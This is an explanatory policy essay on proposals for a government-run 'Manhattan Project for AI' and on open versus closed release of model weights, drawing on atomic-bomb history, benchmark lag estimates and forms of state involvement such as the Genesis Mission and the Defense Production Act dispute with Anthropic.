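# A Manhattan Project for AI, and whether to release base models openly

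## The two questions, and what open and closed release mean

A "Manhattan Project for AI" would be a single, government-directed effort to build the most capable AI systems, modelled on the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The idea entered official debate in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund such a programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. In its fullest form, the project would replace or absorb the private companies that now compete to build such systems.

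A second dispute is over what happens to a model after it is built. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever has that file can run, study and alter the model. The developer can keep the file private or put it online for anyone to download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Several Chinese companies and a few American ones publish theirs.

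The two questions come up together because both concern control of the same file, including who should make it and who should get a copy. A government cannot keep a secret lead in something it has posted on the internet, so an answer to the first question limits the answers to the second. The two policies would also have opposite effects on the concentration of power. A single government project would leave one developer in place of a handful of well-resourced companies, while CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists as a possible benefit of open models that more people can do AI research without relying on such companies.

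### Weights, base models and post-training

A language model calculates what is likely to come next in a text. The weights are the numbers it uses in that calculation. They start out random, so the model's first guesses are worthless. The training software compares each guess with the real text, adjusts the weights so that the next guess is slightly better, and repeats this across an enormous amount of writing. GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced in August 2026, has about 750 billion weights, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

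Finding good values for the weights takes far more computation than copying the finished file, which only requires a download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

The main round of training produces a base model, which only continues text. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?", a base model may well continue it as a forum post, with "I tried salt and now there's a pink ring", or add four more household questions. An assistant built from that base model tells the user to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, and then use a stain remover. The base model already contained this information, and a user could have drawn it out by typing the opening lines of an advice column, but the assistant has learned to answer the question directly.

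Developers teach the model that habit through post-training, a later stage in which they train it on example answers and reward it for good ones. In the same stage, they teach it to decline some requests. A base model hasn't been through post-training, so it continues a request for help with a crime as it would any other text.

Post-training can also add a great deal of ability. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". KrASIA reported that the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

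This matters when deciding whether to publish a base model, because tests run on release day may badly understate what others can later make of it. Z.ai got its results with a professional research staff and a large supply of compute. A well-funded company or a government could repeat the work, but someone with one graphics card could not.

### Degrees of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, and most of the policy argument is about the steps in between.

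At the closed end, a developer uses a model only internally. Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased in this sense. Outsiders can only read what the developer chooses to report about such a model, and they may not know it exists.

One step more open is access for vetted users, who get the model's full capabilities and whose identities the developer knows. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company admitted only trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai also set up a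 tiered programme for GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Most people use frontier models through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. The customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. The developer can log requests, block some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model, and it sets the terms for any fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data). The developer cannot fully prevent distillation, in which a customer collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them.

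When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately, fine-tune it for a new purpose, or examine its inner workings without going through the developer. Some licences forbid particular uses, so Epoch AI's database separates open weights with restricted use, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, from unrestricted ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms have much effect, since developers have little means of enforcing them. They also stress that a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

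Full publication adds the training data and the code. Outsiders can then rebuild the model from scratch, check what went into it and test how training it differently would have changed the result. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for this level and gives EleutherAI's Pythia and the research institute Ai2's OLMo models as examples. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall just short because Nvidia has published much of the data but not all of it. Few prominent models reach this level. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Newspapers that call a leading model open source nearly always mean that its weights are available.

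The missing data and code make little difference to misuse, since the weights are enough to run and modify a model. The data and code matter more to researchers who want to audit a model and to rivals who want to learn how to make one.

A single model can pass through several of these stages in a few weeks. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to subscribers to its coding plan, and planned to add API access soon and release the weights about two weeks after the announcement. A developer can later restrict access by shutting down a service or shortening a list of vetted users, but once the weights are out, vetting no longer keeps anybody from using the model.

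### State or private, open or closed

Who builds a model and who gets the weights are separate choices, which gives four combinations.

| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| **State development** | Proposed: the programme that the U.S.-China commission recommended to Congress, if the government ran it in secret | Real: Switzerland's national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers |
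| **Private development** | Real: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Real: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo |

A secret state project has to sit in the top left. The point of secrecy is to have an ability that rivals lack, and that ability is in the weights. A rival that downloads them gets the ability without paying for the training. So a government that wants a secret lead must keep its weights closed and protect them from theft.

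Keeping weights closed does not require a government project. Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed as private companies selling a service, and they could continue to do so if no government ever built a model. Even if some weights are too dangerous to publish, that alone doesn't justify nationalising AI development, because private developers could keep those weights closed, by choice or by law. Likewise, the argument that a government project would be slow or tyrannical is not a reason to publish weights.

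State development also does not by itself imply secrecy. Mozilla notes that the Swiss consortium released its weights, data and training code. A government that ran a secret project would settle the question of release only for that project's models. It could still let private companies publish weaker ones, and would need some other reason to stop them.

### Who builds frontier models, and how far open weights trail

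Private companies build all of today's leading general models, and the top ones are closed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's general capability index in November 2026. A few weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had stood at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The strongest open-weight models come from China, especially from Moonshot AI and Z.ai, although Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 and China about 10%.

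People usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took scores from an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days back to when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

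Raschka also gives a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured on November 4, when Moonshot AI published the weights. This kind of lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Its growth over the next 29 days therefore doesn't mean the model got worse. Measured at release, the lags have stayed within a few months for years: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

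Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity alone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a version of Epoch's index built only from cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, with a score of 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the closed models with the nearest scores as GPT-5.4, released in March, with 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, with 162. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the best closed models of March or April, six to seven months before the calculation. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

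Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October, so Epoch measured an older open model, GLM-5.3. It counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks. If Epoch had counted from the end of August, when Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights, the same scores would have given a lag of four to six months.

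Much of the remaining difference between estimates seems to come from what the tests measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on attacking three simulated networks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well as a closed model from June. Kimi's weights were released in November, so the gap was about five months, compared with Raschka's two months for the same model on general ability. AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

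The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. If so, public tests somewhat understate the gap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January to May 2026, which is between Raschka's figure and the cyber estimates.

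Raschka's count starts from the day a closed model reached the public. He notes that developers may have hit the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The longer companies hold models back for internal or vetted use, the more his method understates the gap between open models and the best models that exist. It would leave out a secret state project entirely.

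## What the Manhattan Project was, and how far AI resembles it

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946, with British and Canadian help. Its bombs worked by fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Germany in December 1938 and published almost at once. In the spring of 1939 a French team published measurements showing that uranium gave off enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Within weeks the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

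Several physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Two of them, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Albert Einstein signed it. Germany's programme never got beyond the laboratory, but the Allies did not find that out until late 1944.

Even after the warning, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), American work stayed with a small, badly run committee for about three years and cost only $15 million. British scientists were ahead on theory. They sent over a report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, locked it in a safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British programme, flew to America in August 1941 to ask why nobody had answered, and he persuaded leading American physicists to press for a much larger effort. Roosevelt approved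 one that October. The Army took charge in 1942, and the project cost more than a hundred times as much over the next three years as it had over the previous three.

### How the Army organised the work

Roosevelt picked the Army over the Navy for the project because the Army had more experience with large construction jobs. Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, took command in September 1942. When the head of the War Production Board hesitated to give him top priority for scarce materials, Groves threatened to take the matter to the president, and the priority was granted.

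Universities and companies did most of the work under contract. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs. The first plan was to commission the scientists as army officers, but the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi balked and convinced Oppenheimer that others would too. Companies built and ran the factories, among them Tennessee Eastman at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and DuPont at Hanford in Washington State.

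The factories made the material that explodes. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so the plants had to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. The alternative was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it much more easily. In 1942 nobody knew which route would be ready in time for the war, so the project paid for both, along with several competing ways of separating uranium.

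Pursuing several routes at once was expensive. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. But having alternatives saved the plutonium bomb in 1944, when scientists found that reactor-made plutonium would react too early in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. Los Alamos could switch to implosion, a much harder design it had already begun working on, which uses shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later, in August 1945.

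Haste also made the project miss a better way to separate uranium. It gave up on centrifuges because its engineers had settled too quickly on a poor basic design. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war, and these turned out to be about fifty times as efficient as the other methods.

| Spending to the end of 1945 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium separation) | 1,188 | 62.9% |
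| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | |

Plants and materials took just over 90% of the money, and Los Alamos and all the other research took less than 8%. Employment peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944, and around two-thirds of them were construction workers. Ord puts spending in that peak year at 0.4% of American GDP. The whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war.

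### Secrecy and Soviet espionage

Groves kept the sites apart and let each worker know only what the job required. Many people at the plants watched dials without knowing what the machinery made, and perhaps a few dozen people in the country knew the full purpose of the work. Investigators looked into more than 1,500 cases of loose talk.

Few elected officials knew the details of the Manhattan Project. Its six-member policy group included only two, Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, and Roosevelt never attended a meeting. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Groves paid for uranium through an account exempt from the usual audits, so he did not have to brief the Treasury Secretary.

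Soviet intelligence knew far more about the project than Congress did. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British report in September 1941. In March 1943 the Soviets learned from spies that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and that it would make plutonium for a bomb. Their own physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, and had not thought of plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, later handed over a very detailed account of the implosion bomb. Ord cites one Soviet estimate that spies supplied 10,000 typed pages. Most of the spies acted out of conviction, and for much of this time the Soviet Union was an American ally.

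The secrecy itself also revealed information. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that articles on fission had disappeared from American journals. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, partly to establish which facts were still secret. The first version mentioned by mistake that a reactor's waste products can poison it. The second version left that sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission.

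The usual estimate, according to Ord, is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Some historians think it saved less, because Soviet scientists spent so long checking the information they received. Their main difficulty was a shortage of uranium ore, which stolen documents could not fix. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Ord infers that even an AI laboratory guarded as well as Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas within two months to two years. He concludes that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because their lead would give them almost no time for it.

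### One customer and a fixed goal

The Manhattan Project had a single customer, a fixed goal, and one commander. It was secret, needed a scarce material, and relied on physics that scientists mostly understood. AI development shares some of these features and lacks others.

Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project can be useful even where the two differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that they often use the analogy in ways that don't require a close resemblance, such as working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But someone who wants to copy the Manhattan Project needs a closer match, because they are assuming that the same methods would bring the same success.

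AI development most resembles the Manhattan Project in the motives of the people involved. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons for carrying on and found them "eerily similar" to the arguments of AI developers today. U.S. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also made the comparison in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

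The Manhattan Project and AI are funded very differently. Only a government could want an atomic bomb, and only one government paid for this one. AI, as Hatz notes, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, and companies build it for paying customers. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks this is the main difference between the two. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. AI depends on what Tooze calls "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", so halting it might well cause one. A state that took over the leading companies would also take on their customers and creditors, which Groves never had to consider.

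A government may still become AI's most important customer. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the U.S. Military Academy's Modern War Institute, considers what might happen if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every kind of thinking. Such a system might get past an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. A government that expected this would hardly treat the system as an ordinary product, even if many businesses also wanted it. The article also warns that the effects could instead take years to spread, as they did with electricity.

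The Manhattan Project's goal is harder to match in AI. Groves had to deliver a working bomb before the war ended, and the test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 showed that the design worked. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, but some American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had the bomb. The Modern War Institute sees no equivalent for superintelligence, and expects people to recognise it gradually, after arguing over whether it has arrived.

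A government could avoid some of this by choosing a narrower goal. It might ask for a model that finds and repairs the flaws in a given body of critical software, and then test whether the model does so. That goal would fit the Manhattan Project comparison much better than "build AGI", but it would be a weaker reason to absorb a whole industry.

### Known physics, and whether AI has a roadmap

Money helped in 1942 because scientists knew what to spend it on. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that an American programme started in 1932 would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935, even with 40% of GDP. The basic science was too immature, and nobody could have divided the problem into separate jobs such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses.

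Levin and Maas call the extent to which people can divide up a problem its "surface area". More money speeds up progress when the surface area is large, because many teams can work at once, but extra staff make little difference when it is small, because progress then depends on a few insights that have to come in order. A field reaches the "runway" when a huge rise in spending could achieve its goal within several years. As a benchmark for that spending, Levin and Maas used the peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, each about 0.4% of GDP, which was equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year for the United States in 2020.

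Even when a project is ready to begin, its builders may know little about what it will cost. The British report of 1941 estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than forty times that. Physics errors also slowed nearly everyone. German scientists mismeasured graphite, rejected it as a reactor material and never discovered the mistake. British scientists made the same error until the Americans corrected it. The Americans worked for two years on a uranium bomb design that would have fizzled, until the British pointed out the problem. These two partly separate programmes caught each other's mistakes, and merging all the AI laboratories could lose some of that checking.

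In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not reached the runway. No leading laboratory presented a full engineering plan for AGI, and none had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. There were also no credible rumours of a secret state programme. But Levin and Maas allowed that existing methods might already be enough if someone made the models much larger, or that AGI might come from one last cheap discovery, in which case there would never be a runway.

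Private spending on AI has since risen far above $80 billion a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. Levin and Maas had proposed watching for this kind of behaviour, because people with inside knowledge seek far more money when they think they can use it.

Most of the technical signs Levin and Maas list point the same way. One is that progress depends on things money can buy, as AI training depends on chips and electricity. Another is that teams can work on the problem from several directions at once. Some developers can improve a model in post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, while others work on the next base model. A third is that tests give quick results, which is much easier with software than with a reactor. A fourth is a measured relation between what goes into a model and how well it performs. Developers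 have useful estimates of that for particular tests, though not for general intelligence as a whole.

Levin and Maas's first requirement, a list of smaller problems whose solutions would together add up to AGI, is the one AI may not meet. By 1942 physicists could write such a list for the bomb. AI researchers agree much less about what AGI would consist of, and so about what is missing. Confident spending doesn't prove that the goal is within reach, either. Levin and Maas point out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme with similar ambitions, and had badly misjudged how close it was to achieving them.

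In late 2026, the condition appears to be met for making much more capable models, where more money clearly leads to more progress. It is plausible but unproven that the condition is also met for AGI. Settling that question would take either a widely accepted list of what is still missing or a model that most experts agreed was AGI.

But the government would gain less from a runway now than Levin and Maas imagined. They had in mind a programme ten to a hundred times as large as any existing one, beyond the reach of private companies. Ten times what companies spend on AI today would be trillions of dollars a year. Groves could vastly outspend Briggs's committee, but a modern government would find it very hard to outspend the companies by as much. To gain an advantage, it would have to pool their chips and staff, or do something they can't.

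### A scarce material and a well-kept secret

A rival that had the design for a bomb still needed uranium ore, either reactors or separation plants, and years of work. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to bomb material. Hatz describes several proposals to control them much as governments control that material. Chips are physical, and training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them. The United States also has far more AI computing power than China.

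That lead has delayed rivals for much less time than uranium did. Chinese open-weight models trail the best public American ones by only a few months, while the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. Chips also have ordinary commercial uses, so companies sell them more freely than anyone sold enriched uranium.

The bigger difference is how much a thief gains. More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants and materials, so someone who stole the bomb design still faced nearly all the expense. A nuclear state could therefore lose its secrets and keep much of its lead, which was largely in its factories. An AI developer has less protection, because its model's weights are the product itself. Someone who steals them skips the training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

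Scientists were scarce too. Ord estimates that scientific work took only about 8% of the budget, but money could not quickly produce more first-rate physicists. The United States had many of them partly because Hitler had driven them out of Europe. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) names talent and steady research funding as the project's real lessons. This gives a government reason to fund universities and make immigration easier, which it can do without a crash programme.

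AI research began with a much more open culture than the Manhattan Project. The Modern War Institute contrasts the isolation of the bomb scientists with recent AI advances, many of which built on models that other people had published. The top American companies now keep their weights and many of their methods private, so the contrast is weaker than it was. But they hire from one another and sell access to their models, and no wartime censor stops newspapers from reporting their plans. Ord expects designs to be harder to keep secret in peacetime or in a commercial setting than they were at Los Alamos. A government could tighten security a great deal, but it could not make published research secret again.

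### A single command

The Manhattan Project had one clear chain of command, which supporters of an AI project want to copy most. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, in a project led by the U.S. government. He argues that the country cannot leave "random CEOs" with the equivalent of the nuclear button, and that only the government can protect the work from foreign spies.

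In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts part of this comparison. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually help people do great harm. She thinks the analogy is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much power. The analogy fails to capture how the harm happens, because a nuclear order kills people directly, within the hour, while a released model does harm later, when some of its many users use it for crime or sabotage.

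Her own evidence also counts against presidential command as the solution. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. If the problem is that one person decides, moving the decision from a chief executive to a president doesn't solve it.

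The wartime project's command structure also kept out advice the government could have used. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the atomic scientists to stay out of policy. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 others on the project petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had seen full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached the president. Ord calls excluding the scientists a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy at the time came from them.

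A commander also needs people who can tell him when to stop. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, wanted the project to stop if the chance was above about three in a million. They could set such a limit because they understood the physics well enough to calculate the odds. Nobody can yet do this for a highly capable AI system. Groves had to control only people, because a bomb has no goals of its own. The Modern War Institute finds no nuclear counterpart to the alignment problem, the task of making a highly capable AI system reliably do what its makers intend.

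Gibbons thinks command, safety and the Manhattan Project label itself are neglected parts of the comparison. The U.S.-China commission had asked for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, whereas Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

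## Forms a government AI project could take

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for arrangements as different as a research grant and the seizure of a company. These arrangements differ mainly in who owns the model's weights, who decides whether to release them, and who can stop the work. A government can have some of these powers without the others.

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who decides on release | Who can stop the work |
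|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy and shared infrastructure | The company or university that trains the model | The owner | The owner; the government can only withdraw its support |
| Procurement | Usually the developer, which sells access | The developer, within the contract | The developer; the government can cancel its own order |
| Part ownership | The company | The company's managers and board, unless the state's shares carry a veto | The same people |
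| Compulsory orders | The developer | The developer, except where an order says otherwise | The developer, except for work under a valid order |
| Merger under state direction | Whoever the founding law or contracts name | The project's leaders, under the government | The government, or a board set up by law |
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The state |

These are the usual cases, but a contract can change them. Regulation, such as the June 2026 executive order on model review, does not make the government an owner or a customer.

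### Shared infrastructure and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a mild form of government AI project. The Department of Energy, led by Chris Wright, runs it and wants American researchers and engineers to be twice as productive, and their work to have twice the effect, in ten years' time (Department of Energy, 2026). The department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, contribute supercomputers, data and experimental equipment.

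Genesis is mainly a way for scientists to use AI. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* describes it as an effort to build AI into the Energy Department's research and operations. The department showed a recorded demonstration of the platform in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that a researcher picks a frontier model, generates a key and starts work without waiting for a purchase to go through. The companies that built those models keep the weights. The department could stop using a company's model, but this gives it no say over what the company trains or releases next.

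On the same day, the department announced awards to 278 teams from 342 institutions. Most were small first-phase grants, and the largest was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 12 larger awards in October, worth $159 million, and puts the first year's total at 297 projects. The department now describes the whole programme as harnessing "Super Intelligence", but the projects are narrower than that suggests. One simulates an experimental fusion device, another expands a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third designs chips that can survive in space.

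The funding is also modest. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several agencies were contributing to the $5 billion. Some of it may not be new money for science, though the programme's head, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to models. That is more than the department has announced in awards to the research teams, so some of the subsidy goes from the companies to the state.

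### Procurement and the Commission's recommendation

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls on lawmakers to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This proposal brought the phrase into official debate. It sounds far more drastic than Genesis, but the two specific actions the commission lists are about purchasing.

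The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". A company that knows the government will buy from it for several years can more safely build a data centre or borrow money for one. The second is for the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others. Groves used a similar rating, called AAA, to get materials for the bomb.

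The recommendation gives no budget and does not mention merging companies, taking shares in them or owning their models' weights. It lets whoever writes the contracts decide whether to release the models. Advocates of a government takeover of AI development can cite the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project, but the measures it proposed do not support their case.

The contracts would also need a clearer goal. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A model could match an ordinary person at everything and still fall well short of the best mathematicians. A government paying for AGI would have to decide which of these two standards it wanted met. The Obsolete Newsletter objected more fundamentally that the commission was calling for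 a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump began talking about the government taking stakes in AI companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes news reports in which he called the idea "almost a partnership with the American public" and said he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake the same month. In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

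Owning 5% or half of a company would not by itself settle who controls its models. Shareholders elect a company's board but do not normally vote on whether to release a product. The other shareholders can easily outvote an owner of 5%. An owner of exactly half the votes can block anything that needs a majority, but needs the support of at least one other shareholder to pass anything.

The terms of a government's shares can matter more than their number. Techdirt mentions that Trump's government had earlier taken stakes in US Steel and Intel. At US Steel, the government holds a single "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. At Intel, it took about a tenth of the stock but no seat on the board. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of weights or the start of a large training run, which would give it more control over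 the models than an ordinary 5% stake.

Part ownership would also give the government a conflict of interest that a regulator without shares wouldn't have. If the public received dividends from companies that sell access to closed models, publishing the weights or halting a profitable model on safety grounds would reduce that income.

### Compulsory orders and the Anthropic dispute

The main law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 law's three remaining parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains several other powers, including one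 to collect information. President Biden used that power in a since-rescinded order to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act much more forcefully, against Anthropic. The company's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to agree. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* lists the threats as cancelling the company's $200 million contract, declaring it a "supply chain risk", or invoking the Act. A senior official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said the Act would make Anthropic let the military use its tools "if they want to or not".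 Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that Congress had not passed the law to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks that Hegseth probably meant Title I of the Act, and that the reach of Title I depends on what the government demands. If the government only wanted its requests to Claude answered before other customers', the law would support the demand, because agencies regularly use the Act this way.

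A demand for the same model without the contract's restrictions is harder to judge. The government could say it was asking for an existing product on different terms, and Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording slightly favours the government.

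An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would have the weakest legal basis. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Under the same rule, a company that sells only access to its model would have a good argument against an order to hand over the weights. Rozenshtein compares a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but that case involved a weaker law, so it is only a partial guide. A retraining order would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, because a court might treat a company's choices about its model's outputs as expression.

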